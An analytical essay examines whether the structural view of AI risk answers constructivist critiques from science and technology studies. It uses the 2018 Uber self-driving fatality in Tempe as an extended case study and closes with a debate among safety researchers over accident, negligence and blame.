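# Does the structural view of AI risk answer constructivist critiques?

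## The structural perspective on AI risk and the objections it is said to answer

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. For much of the 2010s, researchers in the field sorted potential harms into those from systems going wrong and those from people misusing them. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that this division left out a great deal. They proposed a structural perspective, which examines how AI changes the incentives and environment people act in, and how these in turn shape AI. On this view, competition between companies or distrust between states can cause harm from AI, just as faulty software can.

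Science and technology studies (STS) is the study of how people make science and technology, and how these and society shape each other. Many STS scholars are constructivists about technology and risk. They hold that social groups shape technologies and what counts as a risk, and that both could have turned out otherwise. Since the 1980s, some of them have criticised professional risk analysts for studying the device and neglecting the society around it. An AI safety researcher who meets this criticism today can reply that it describes a narrow technical field that the structural perspective has moved beyond.

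### Accidents, misuse and structure

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is an example of the narrow technical view. They defined accidents as harmful behaviour that the designers of a machine learning system did not intend, for instance because they had specified the wrong objective. They supported work on economics and policy but left it out of the paper. That is reasonable for one paper about engineering, but it means that a reader could understand the whole agenda without learning anything about the companies that would carry it out.

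Three years later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about AI risk for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. By then, most introductions to the subject divided it into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define accident risk as harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and crashing. Misuse risk is harm from people using AI unethically, such as by faking a video to disrupt politics. People who worry about accidents try to build systems that engineers can understand and that do not fail catastrophically under new conditions, while those who worry about misuse consider holding back publication or restricting access.

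Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that both approaches focus on the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on plainly dangerous technology, and punishment for culpable individuals. Most causal chains are longer, and a longer chain offers more places to intervene.

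They illustrate this with the outbreak of the First World War, which, on one prominent reading, the European railways helped to bring about. Mobilisation depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and could not mobilise partially, and states that mainly feared attack ended up in a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. The article concedes that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example only has to show that a technology can do damage in this way without malfunction or malice.

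The most exact part of the article is a counterfactual test, in which an analyst imagines that one agent had behaved differently and estimates how far the chance of a given harm would have fallen. An analyst of misuse imagines a malicious person with other motives or without access to the tool, and an analyst of accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases the change makes a large difference. The structural perspective starts from the assumption that in many situations such a change would make almost no difference. A structural risk is a possible harm that changing one person, organisation or system would not have prevented. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which event set it off.

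To apply the test, suppose five companies each skip a month of safety checks because they expect a rival to release first. If one company restores the checks, its customers go to the other four, which still release systems that missed those checks. One company acting alone therefore barely reduces the danger, which a rule binding all five would remove.

The case also shows that the test's result depends on which agent the analyst picks. Replacing one engineer may change nothing, whereas replacing the head of the largest company or the national regulator may change a lot, and the article gives no rule for choosing between them. The test also does not determine fault, since a company that skipped its checks may have acted wrongly even if its restraint would have saved nobody.

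The article then traces causes in two directions, the first from AI to structure. Nuclear deterrence rests on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state could doubt that its own weapons would survive, and in a crisis even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to act first. The resulting war need not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is. They also give less dramatic examples: markets tip towards monopoly because AI favours large firms, workers lose their jobs because capital becomes a cheaper substitute, and privacy erodes because personal data becomes easier to collect and sell.

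In the other direction, existing structures shape how people build and use AI. The article's main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which it traces to career and market pressures on the engineers. It also cites Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who expected the United States to take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from fighting at machine speed. Someone in that position can fully understand the accident risk and still accept it.

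Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to institutions for remedies. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives of every company at once, and the usual obstacle is that regulators lack resources and competence. No such authority exists between countries, so governments have to agree on norms, monitor compliance and punish breaches. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as evidence that rivals have sometimes managed this, at least for a while. They also want social scientists and historians to join the work, because these scholars spend careers studying how outcomes such as segregation and war come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. They argue that nobody can understand structural causes without that expertise.

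### From a perspective to a framework

The phrase spread before its meaning was settled. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal study of the European Union's AI law, lists structural risks alongside accident and misuse risks as the risks that organisations need to manage. It cites the Lawfare article in a footnote, but treats structural risk as a category of risk rather than a way of looking at risk.

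In the same year, Sam Clarke of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Jess Whittlestone tried to reverse this in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on a forum that many safety researchers read. They argue that structural risk is first of all a perspective, which one can take on any risk, including those that look like accidents or misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural, but one can ask how much structural causes contribute to a given danger and how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

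They then allow two loose groupings back in. The first contains AI risks with structural causes. For example, a research culture that rewards publication can spread a model that other people then misuse. The second contains risks that do not look like AI risks but have AI among their causes, such as the nuclear scenario, or machine-made misinformation so widespread that the public cannot respond together to a crisis. The post defines structural factors narrowly, as only those incentives that make actors, even competent and well-meaning ones, more likely to do harmful things. Clarke later came to doubt the vocabulary, remarking in a comment under the post that talk of structure mostly adds confusing abstraction, and that the thing to remember is that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, often from a mix of all three.

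Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) develops the perspective into a framework. It defines structural risk as the dynamics that arise when advanced AI enters a wider social and technical system, "including reciprocal chains of events, incentive structures, and power asymmetries". Kilian keeps Clarke's two groupings under new names. An antecedent structural cause is a social condition that comes before the AI hazard. His example is the norm among programmers of releasing their work in full, which can give a capable model to people who strip out its safeguards. In an antecedent AI system cause, the technology comes first, as when recommendation algorithms gradually shift what their users want. He also adds feedback loops, in which rivalry speeds up deployment, which then intensifies the rivalry. He admits that sorting causes this way is something of a chicken-and-egg problem.

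In Kilian's account, trust, power and incentives drive all of this, and he traces each from the individual up to the whole world. He proposes to study them with scenarios and computer simulation. Some of his causal claims go further than his evidence supports; on social media and elections, he relies heavily on what people widely believe. But his framework includes things that the forum post's definition leaves out. He writes that the urgency of an AI race ties governments to a small group of companies and calls this a subtle form of state capture, citing Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry. That passage counts against the claim that structural analysts have nothing to say about power, although he treats power as one more variable for the analyst to map.

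### Constructivism about risk

Constructivists accept that dangers are real. The sociologist Michael Carolan grants that the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people and that ultraviolet light can cause skin cancer. But he argues that the link between a real danger and what people call a risk always passes through social processes, and that dangerous things mean nothing to us until they have gone through those processes.

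Stephen Hilgartner, an STS scholar at Cornell University, analyzes that passage. In *The Politics of Risk*, he says a definition of risk has three components: a "risk object" (what people hold to be the source of danger), a harm, and a causal link between them. People struggle over what counts as the risk object. Those who want to emplace a risk object argue that it exists, that it matters and that existing controls are inadequate, while those who want to displace it deny the danger, or set up controls and call them adequate.

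Hilgartner's example is car safety in the United States. Early efforts aimed at preventing accidents. A Berkeley Media Studies Group memo (2004) recounts that in the 1930s a few physicians, engineers and crash investigators concluded that car design was causing many of the injuries. They asked for seat belts and less rigid steering columns, but manufacturers at first took no interest. A generation later, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader forced the issue. Hilgartner's list of Nader's risk objects includes the "second collision", in which the occupant hits the inside of the car, the Chevrolet Corvair with its built-in tendency to oversteer, irresponsible corporate officials and inadequate regulations. The injuries were the same under either description, but now somebody other than the driver had to act. Jameson Wetmore's history of these disputes, *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities*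 (2004), concludes more generally that whoever controlled the precise definition of risk had the upper hand in deciding both the solution and who was responsible for it.

Boholm and Corvellec (2011), in *A relational theory of risk*, point out that a risk also needs an object at risk, something that people value and believe to be under threat. Whoever defines a risk therefore also decides whose losses count, and people can dispute that choice too.

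In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner objected to the word "risk" itself. He gives the example of a deep, open pit beside the path that children take to school. Calling the pit a hazard implies that the responsible party should fill it or fence it, whereas calling it a risk starts a discussion about how likely a fall is, how certain the evidence is, and whether a fence is worth the money. People speak of taking a risk when they expect to gain something by it, so critics who agree to discuss the risks of an industrial practice concede, usually without noticing, that the practice brings some good and that they receive a share of it. They also take on the burden of proof, and the practice continues while the experts refine their estimates.

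Winner allowed an exception that matters for AI. He thought "risk" was an entirely suitable word when the effects of a technology are very uncertain, as with possible mishaps involving recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes in the laboratory. Much of what AI safety researchers fear has not happened and may never happen, so by Winner's standard they may speak of risk. The exception covers less of the structural agenda than one might expect, because people who have already lost jobs or privacy to AI are closer to the children beside the pit. Winner also warned that the exception could spread. An escape from the laboratory is a question of risk, but whether people should take control of human evolution is a different question, and he feared that the early focus on risk would crowd it out for decades.

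Sheila Jasanoff, who helped to found STS at Harvard University, argues in *The Songlines of Risk* (1999) that a framework such as risk "builds upon underlying social models of agency, causality, and responsibility", which an analyst has to assume before measuring anything. Her example is how American regulators assess cancer risk. Their classical model estimates how much exposure to a single substance raises the chance of disease. It deals poorly with the combined effect of several substances, the extra danger to asbestos workers who smoke, and the concentration of many sources of pollution among poor and minority residents. A regulator could therefore get the figure right for each chemical and still miss a neighbourhood where people breathe all of them. In a later summary of her research in *Risk and Regulation*, Jasanoff adds that once social preferences enter a method in this way, they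 become invisible and people mistake them for technique.

Jasanoff's 1999 essay sorts the critics of risk regulation into three schools. The first, the realists, treat risks as facts that experts can measure, and when regulation fails they blame institutions that lack competence or political will. The second school holds that history, politics and culture influence how every society views its risks, and asks for wider negotiation over them. The third, for which Jasanoff cites Winner, treats talk about risk as a way of distributing power, because it makes some people experts and leaves others with nothing admissible to say. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reason as the first school does when they name under-resourced and insufficiently competent regulators as the main domestic obstacle, so their concern with institutions does not in itself make them constructivists.

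### Four objections

None of these authors sets out the critique as a list, and the division into four objections that follows is this reference's own.

The objection about causes is that risk analysts look only at the device, its user or its engineer and leave out organisations and institutions. Jasanoff's example of single chemicals illustrates this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the same complaint about their own field when they criticise its preoccupation with the last causal step. In Hilgartner's terms, they emplace a new risk object, the pattern of incentives, alongside the faulty system and the malicious user.

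Constructivists hold that things could have gone differently. Their objection about necessity is that risk analysts treat competition and the direction of technology as given, when they are choices that could be changed. The extreme opposite of constructivism is technological determinism, the family of views that technology follows its own path and shapes society more than people can steer it. Dafoe has written about determinism at length elsewhere. The treaties cited in the 2019 article show that governments can alter the terms on which they compete. But the article mentions the direction and pace of technological change only to say that they are hard to predict, and it does not discuss who chooses which systems to build.

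The third objection, about definitions, is that risk analysts do not ask who decides what counts as a risk, or whom that decision serves. It comes from Hilgartner and Jasanoff, and critics have since applied it to AI. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that AI risk management is heading towards practices that suit large technology companies and the technical experts they employ. *AI Development for the Public Interest*, a 2021 paper on the step from "abstraction traps" to sociotechnical risks, asks AI safety and two neighbouring fields to examine their inherited assumptions about risk more reflexively. Jasanoff, who has studied risk for decades, told a Harvard Gazette podcast (2024) that she was struck by how inexplicit the idea of a threat from AI remained. Zwetsloot and Dafoe touch on definitions when they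 write that international norms require "a sufficiently common definition of a problem". They treat disagreement over the definition as an obstacle to cooperation, whereas for Wetmore's car makers and safety advocates the definition was the main thing at stake.

The last objection is that risk analysts spread causes so widely that nobody with power has to answer for the harm. The avalanche analogy invites this objection because a slope cannot be held responsible. Constructivists have a weaker case here than with the other three objections. In discussing the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, Jasanoff begins with the frozen rubber seal, turns to the managers who failed to pass on the engineers' concerns, and then cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who found that no single agent was necessarily to blame. Jasanoff reports this as an advance in understanding, and wonders in passing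 whether "responsibility" is a useful term at all. A critic who demands both more attention to organisations and a culprit is asking for two things that are in tension. The demand for somebody answerable owes more to Winner, whose example of the pit includes a responsible party from the first sentence, and to Nader.

### The reply

The reply to constructivist critics is that structural accounts of AI risk already include what they ask for. The weak version says that the critics describe the field as it was in 2016 and that it has since changed. A better version adds that AI safety researchers recognized the field's narrowness themselves, asked historians and social scientists for help, and later began studying power and state capture. These researchers also contributed a test, which the critics' texts mostly lack, that policymakers can use to determine when action against one company would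 be useless and only a rule covering all companies would work.

The strongest version of the reply also covers the objection about definitions. Who gets to define a risk depends on who pays for research, who sits on standards committees and who is able to wait for better evidence. A defender can say that these are incentives and positions of power, so the structural perspective already includes them. Nothing in Kilian's framework prevents an analyst from tracing how a company's influence shapes the official list of AI risks.

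That argument shows that structural analysts could do such work, but the reply is that they already have, which requires several kinds of evidence. On causes, the reply would be stronger if research on organisations and institutions made up a real part of safety research. The current evidence is mixed. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) state that work on AI risk still concentrates on what systems can do and pays far less attention to whether the organisations building them tend to drift towards failure. Seven years after the Lawfare article, that counts against the claim that the field has moved on. But Barkett and colleagues help fill this gap themselves, and their work shows that sociology is reaching the field, though slowly. They compare AI developers with the organisations behind Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident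 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and they take the term "normalization of deviance" from Vaughan.

An analyst's vocabulary is weak evidence of whether they have answered an objection. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on the history of disasters to warn that the work of discovering risks can become an empty ritual that leaves everyone with the sense that somebody is managing them. A company could add a heading for structural risks to its safety policy and change nothing else. The same caution applies to the objection about necessity, since an analyst can describe the pressures of an AI race in detail but advise only on how to live with them, without treating competition as a choice.

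The reply faces a harder test on definitions, because analysts have to examine their own categories. Jasanoff, in *Technologies of Humility*, names four matters that governments should examine when they face the unknown: framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. Structural writers already study vulnerability, and Kilian's interest in power leads him to partly address distribution. Framing is harder for them to address. The reply would be stronger if structural researchers asked why people in their field fear the dangers they do, or if people outside the field could change the list of dangers, and weaker if the researchers used the word "structural" for one more class of danger that experts identify and officials manage.

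The critics also have to show that their objection applies to structural work and that evidence could answer it. If they attack only the accident view and never mention structural work, the reply is right about them, whatever its other faults. If they take any analysis by experts as confirming their complaint, no structural account could ever satisfy them. Nader's campaign suggests that they can ask for both wider causes and clear responsibility without asking for the impossible. He blamed the design of the car, the officials who approved it and the rules that let them, and somebody could be held responsible for each.

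## The 2018 Uber self-driving car death in Tempe, Arizona

The Uber crash, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of incentives shaping AI, is also one of the best documented failures of an AI system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was behind the wheel.

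The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report twenty months later. Most of what follows about the crash comes from that report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software sorted objects into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other", and used the category to predict each object's path. For instance, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them every time it changed the object's category.

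| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, in turn | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
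| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The software had never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because she was not at a crosswalk, and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Away from a crosswalk, the software could predict that someone would cross the road only by tracking their movement, and only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian. Yet Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for it.

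Uber had also limited the car's emergency braking in three ways. Volvo's built-in system, which warns the driver and then brakes automatically, was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritise between commands from both systems. Uber's own software waited one second after recognising an emergency, which Uber said was to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. And if the hardest braking Uber allowed could not avoid a collision, the software did not brake hard just to reduce the impact. In each case Uber relied on the driver, but the software did not alert her during the one-second wait.

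Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for about a third of the drive, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, doubled as safety manager. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Arizona did not ask companies that tested with a person in the car for an application or safety plan. The federal road safety regulator only invited them to submit self-assessments,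 which it did not evaluate.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It said that Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs also contributed. The medical examiner recorded the manner of death as an accident, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, rejected the word "accident" in a concurring statement and called the crash predictable and avoidable. The AI safety researcher David Krueger has since argued the same about such cases in general.

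### Faulty perception or market pressure

On a technical reading, the car failed because it could not identify what was in front of it. Robohub's *Almost Every Thing That Went Wrong in the Uber Fatality Is Both Terrible and Expected* argues that even simple early prototypes should detect an obstacle and stop, but that developers must expect failures this bad and plan for them, mainly through the safety driver.

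Nine months before the final report, Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the technical reading had missed the point. They wrote that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

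The final report restores part of the technical reading. The sensors detected an object in time, but the software did not recognise that it was about to cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, braking within Uber's limits could have slowed the car but not prevented the collision. Volvo's system might have prevented it: in Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. But Uber gave technical reasons for switching off Volvo's system, and the story about impressing the chief executive concerns Uber's own software. The 2019 article treats the two systems as one emergency brake.

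The NTSB does not mention career or market pressure either. The evidence for such pressure comes from journalists. Carl Macrae, who studies organisational risk at Nottingham University Business School, analysed 48 documents about the crash, 23 of them press reports, in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022). According to the press reports, Uber introduced targets in November 2017 that allowed at most one "bad experience" per ride, and engineers removed emergency braking a few days later. The unit's leaders were meanwhile preparing a test ride for the new chief executive. They justified the change on safety grounds, saying that sudden braking might surprise other road users. Macrae considers the reporting well sourced, though he usually adds the word "reportedly".

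The NTSB's silence is weak evidence against this account, because the agency mostly recorded the reasons Uber gave, and a company is unlikely to volunteer that it disabled a brake to please its chief executive. Uber's actions after the crash fit the structural reading quite well. Within nine months, its engineers had moved their radar to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority. The technical obstacles were real, but Uber could have removed them earlier if it had cared enough to. Uber also told investigators that having one driver per car allowed it to run more test vehicles. Pressure to move fast probably shaped these decisions, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented a motive as established when only the press had reported it.

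Competition between states is easier to document. Macrae notes that Uber chose Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California had revoked its licences for flouting the rules. According to a University of York course on FutureLearn, Arizona's governor welcomed Uber's cars in December 2016 "with open arms and wide open roads" and mocked California for its bureaucracy. A state that tightens its rules alone may lose the tests to a neighbour. The structural perspective explains this pressure to keep rules light, which the software and the driver's behaviour cannot explain.

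The death does not count as a structural risk under the counterfactual test, because an attentive driver would probably have prevented it. But replacing Vasquez would have made the fleet little safer, since Uber had caught many of her colleagues using phones.

### Beliefs as well as incentives

Macrae sorts the sources of the crash into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural ones. He uses "structural" for the way parts of a system depend on one another, so that a failure in one spreads to the next. This has little to do with incentives. In Tempe, the software put the pedestrian in the wrong category, so it predicted her movement wrongly and did not brake early. Macrae puts market pressure under culture, because he is interested in what people at Uber believed about the market. In 2016 Uber's then chief executive said that if the company was not among the first to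 sell self-driving rides, it would be "no longer a thing".

The unit's leaders also focused heavily on how many miles its cars drove, which Macrae considers largely unrelated to progress in the technology. Uber later conceded that counting miles could create perverse incentives. Macrae's epistemic sources of risk concern what the organisation failed to learn. One test car drove on the pavement and another nearly hit a vehicle in the next lane, but Uber reportedly took days to review these incidents. A few days before Herzberg's death, a manager who thought the fleet had outgrown the company's ability to study such events recommended that Uber drive the cars no more than necessary.

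An analyst of incentives asks what people stood to gain or lose. Macrae also explains how they came to treat miles driven as progress, and why a warning from inside the company did not stop the cars. A structural analyst could accept nearly all of this without changing method, because beliefs and habits would become further causes to trace. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked for social scientists to help trace such causes. The structural perspective therefore handles the objection about causes well in this case.

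Macrae calls his framework provisional because it is based on a single case. He identifies 24 patterns of failure but does not rank them by how much each contributed. A reader can learn much from his analysis about why Herzberg died and still not know who should be held responsible.

### Who answered for the death

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but that charges against the driver, Vasquez, were possible. A year later, an Arizona prosecutor decided that the company was not criminally liable (CityLab 2019). No manager or engineer at Uber faced charges, and the state prosecuted only Vasquez. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, as the human-factors website Visual Expert records, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

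The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the machine's reputation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) developed the idea from older disasters, such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Operators there misjudged the state of the reactor partly because the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level in a crucial tank, but newspapers reported human error. She observes that after the Tempe crash, coverage soon turned to the driver as the cause once footage from inside the car was public.

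Elish wrote before the NTSB published its final report, which supports her in one respect. The NTSB accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and it described Vasquez's long distraction as typical of what happens when they try. It still named her failure to monitor as the probable cause. Visual Expert calls that conclusion highly surprising, given what the NTSB had accepted.

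The case fits her idea badly in another respect. Vasquez could have braked at any moment, and the NTSB estimated that she had time to do so. She also knew that Uber banned phones. She deserved some of the blame, but it is harder to defend holding nobody else criminally responsible. Other people had decided to remove the second driver, leave the recordings unwatched and let the car wait before braking.

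A structural analyst can accept much of Elish's argument as a claim about incentives. If police and newspapers blame the driver, the company pays less for an unsafe design and has less reason to improve it, so prosecuting only the driver may make the next crash more likely. But Elish also wants to identify who had control in order to assign responsibility. Explaining the crash by market pressure does not do this, and can even excuse the managers who gave in to that pressure. The analyst would need a separate account of what those managers owed to other people. The structural perspective allows for such an account but does not provide one, so the objection about responsibility stands.

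### The road as a laboratory

In *Who Killed Elaine Herzberg?* (2020), Jack Stilgoe, an STS scholar at University College London, writes that Herzberg did not know she was part of an experiment. The idea has a longer history in STS. In 1988, after the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters, the sociologist Brian Wynne described technology as a large-scale, real-time experiment whose implications nobody can fully know in advance (*We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, Issues in Science and Technology). That description was close to literal in Arizona, where, according to FutureLearn, Uber had been testing for several months before the governor announced it to the public.

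An economist would call the danger to pedestrians an externality, because Uber gained the data while imposing the risk on people outside the bargain. A structural analyst can say this too, and can recommend strict liability or compulsory insurance so that the company bears the cost. Stilgoe's point about the experiment also raises the question of who may turn a public street into a test site. If Arizona had corrected Uber's incentives so well that its cars hardly ever hurt anyone, the residents of Tempe would have been safer, but they would still have had no say in whether the tests took place. Structural analysts can use their existing methods to study how cities obtain consent, but they would need to add a reason to care about consent even where the expected harm is small.

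Comparing states is more helpful than either theory for addressing the objection about necessity. California had regulated self-driving tests since 2014 and required a permit. After the crash, Pennsylvania published guidance under which companies testing above 25 miles per hour needed a second person in the car or a driver with enhanced training. The same industry was developing the same technology under quite different rules, so the conditions on Mill Avenue were a choice. Structural analysts can accept that conclusion, since they recommend changing the rules.

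### The pedestrian the software did not expect

The NTSB's explanation of the software uses "jaywalking" as a neutral description, but the historian Peter Norton showed in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) that the word began as an insult. In the early twentieth century, Americans generally regarded city streets as open to people on foot, and when cars began killing many of them, the public mostly blamed the drivers. In 1923, tens of thousands of people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a device that would limit cars to 25 miles per hour. Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned successfully against it. They and their allies also promoted the term "jaywalker", from "jay", slang for an ignorant country person, to shift blame onto pedestrians. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted a traffic code that restricted where people could cross, and other cities copied it.

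The category of jaywalking figured in the law, the police response and the news coverage of the case. Arizona law required Herzberg to use a crosswalk or give way. According to Streetsblog USA's *If Self-Driving Cars Aren't Safer Than Human Drivers* (2018), Tempe police hurried to clear Uber because she had crossed outside a crosswalk. The article also cited a local reporter's observation that people often crossed at that spot. A news story carried by KPBS (2019) stated that the car had failed to recognise Herzberg as a "jaywalking pedestrian". At the site, signs directed pedestrians to a crosswalk 380 feet to the north, but the wide central strip had brick paving that looked like a footpath leading to the road.

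Norton's history helps to explain why tying pedestrians to crosswalks could seem acceptable in software for a car on public streets, and why so many people found it natural to start with what Herzberg had done wrong. It does not prove that the law caused the gap in the software. The car's maps recorded fixed features of the road, and an engineer might tie pedestrians to crosswalks simply because that is convenient.

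A structural analyst can easily accept part of Norton's argument. Car dealers had a commercial motive to redefine the street, and once they had succeeded, the law gave later companies less reason to worry about people who crossed outside crosswalks. This explanation is still about incentives, but over a century instead of a few months. It is harder for the analyst to accept the rest if their own list of causes includes "pedestrian outside a crosswalk", as the NTSB's does. To follow Norton, the analyst has to explain why that entry is on the list and ask who benefits from it. This is the objection about definitions, and meeting it requires a change of method, because an analyst who asks what made a given failure more likely has already decided what counts as the failure.

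The choice of definition affects the remedy. After the crash, Uber changed its software to account for pedestrians crossing mid-block. The city of Tempe tore out the brick path, covered the ground with rocks that were hard to walk on, and put up more signs against crossing. An analyst who counted only collisions would record both responses as improvements in safety, even though Tempe's required pedestrians, rather than the car, to adapt.

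## The dispute among safety researchers over accidents, negligence and blame

In the Tempe case, the structural perspective could explain why Uber took risks but not who should be held responsible for them. AI safety researchers have argued about the same problem. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) asked his colleagues to stop sorting existential risk from AI, chiefly the risk of human extinction, into accidents and misuse.

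Krueger thinks most of this risk is structural, "like climate change". He expects companies to deploy AI negligently unless governments regulate it, as he would with any technology that can greatly harm outsiders. He argues that calling a resulting disaster an "accident" absolves the people who researched, built or deployed the system, although they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. But most people are somewhat selfish, he writes, and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

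Krueger therefore uses the structural perspective to assign blame. If he is right, the objection about responsibility applies to the older vocabulary of accidents, which let people escape blame, rather than to the structural perspective.

### Which word excuses

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the words have the opposite effect on him. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" sounds to him as if the problem lay in the structure and no specific person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still thought that "structural risk" was often the better description. He worried that without it people would only tell developers to be more careful and would overlook the incentives to be less careful.

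Olivier Coutu wrote that road safety specialists are giving up the word "accident", and compared it to a child's excuse for breaking a vase. Steven Byrnes answered that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Usage varies, so the choice of word settles little. Byrnes wanted to keep some term for harm that the designers did not intend, because newcomers tend to assume that talk of extinction is about someone causing it on purpose. But he came to agree that accident and misuse do not cover everything. In his example, two countries' AI systems wipe out humanity while fighting each other. The systems are trying to win, as the generals wanted, and neither side need be a bad actor.

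When someone proposed "recklessness" instead, Rob Bensinger objected that a machine learning researcher who does not feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was meant for other people.

### The legal scale

A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested borrowing five grades from the law: intent, oblique intent, recklessness, negligence and accident. Krueger's post included a slide on the same subject, adapted from the work of Hal Ashton of University College London. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) explains the grades using mainly English and American criminal law, and warns that their names and meanings differ between countries.

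Suppose a company sells an AI system that calculates drug doses for hospitals. It releases an update two days before a rival's launch, the updated system makes errors, and several patients die. The release, the rival and the deaths are the same in every row of this table.

| Grade | The company's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Intent | It released the update in order to kill patients |
| Oblique intent | It wanted only the sales, but knew that deaths were virtually certain |
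| Recklessness | It knew of a substantial risk of deaths and released the update without adequate justification |
| Negligence | It did not know of the risk, but a reasonable company would have found it |
| Accident | It did not know, and nobody could have expected it to |

Intent depends on what the company wanted, while the other grades differ only in what it knew or should have known. Ashton illustrates oblique intent with a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die, and English courts can treat that knowledge as enough for murder.

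Recklessness has two tests under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted. The person must have been aware of the risk, and taking it must have been unacceptable by an outside standard. Bensinger's researcher could therefore be reckless without feeling reckless. The standard also depends on what is at stake, so a 0.5 per cent chance of killing someone is harder to justify than the same chance of breaking a window. Small risks add up when a company takes them repeatedly. If each of 200 hospitals independently faces a 0.5 per cent chance of a fatal error, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

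Applied to the same case, the structural test gives the same result in every row, including the one in which the company wanted to kill people. If the company had held back, the hospitals might have bought the rival's system, with similar errors and deaths. The test therefore cannot distinguish a company that intended the deaths from one that was unlucky. An analyst can say both that competition explains the release and that the company was reckless.

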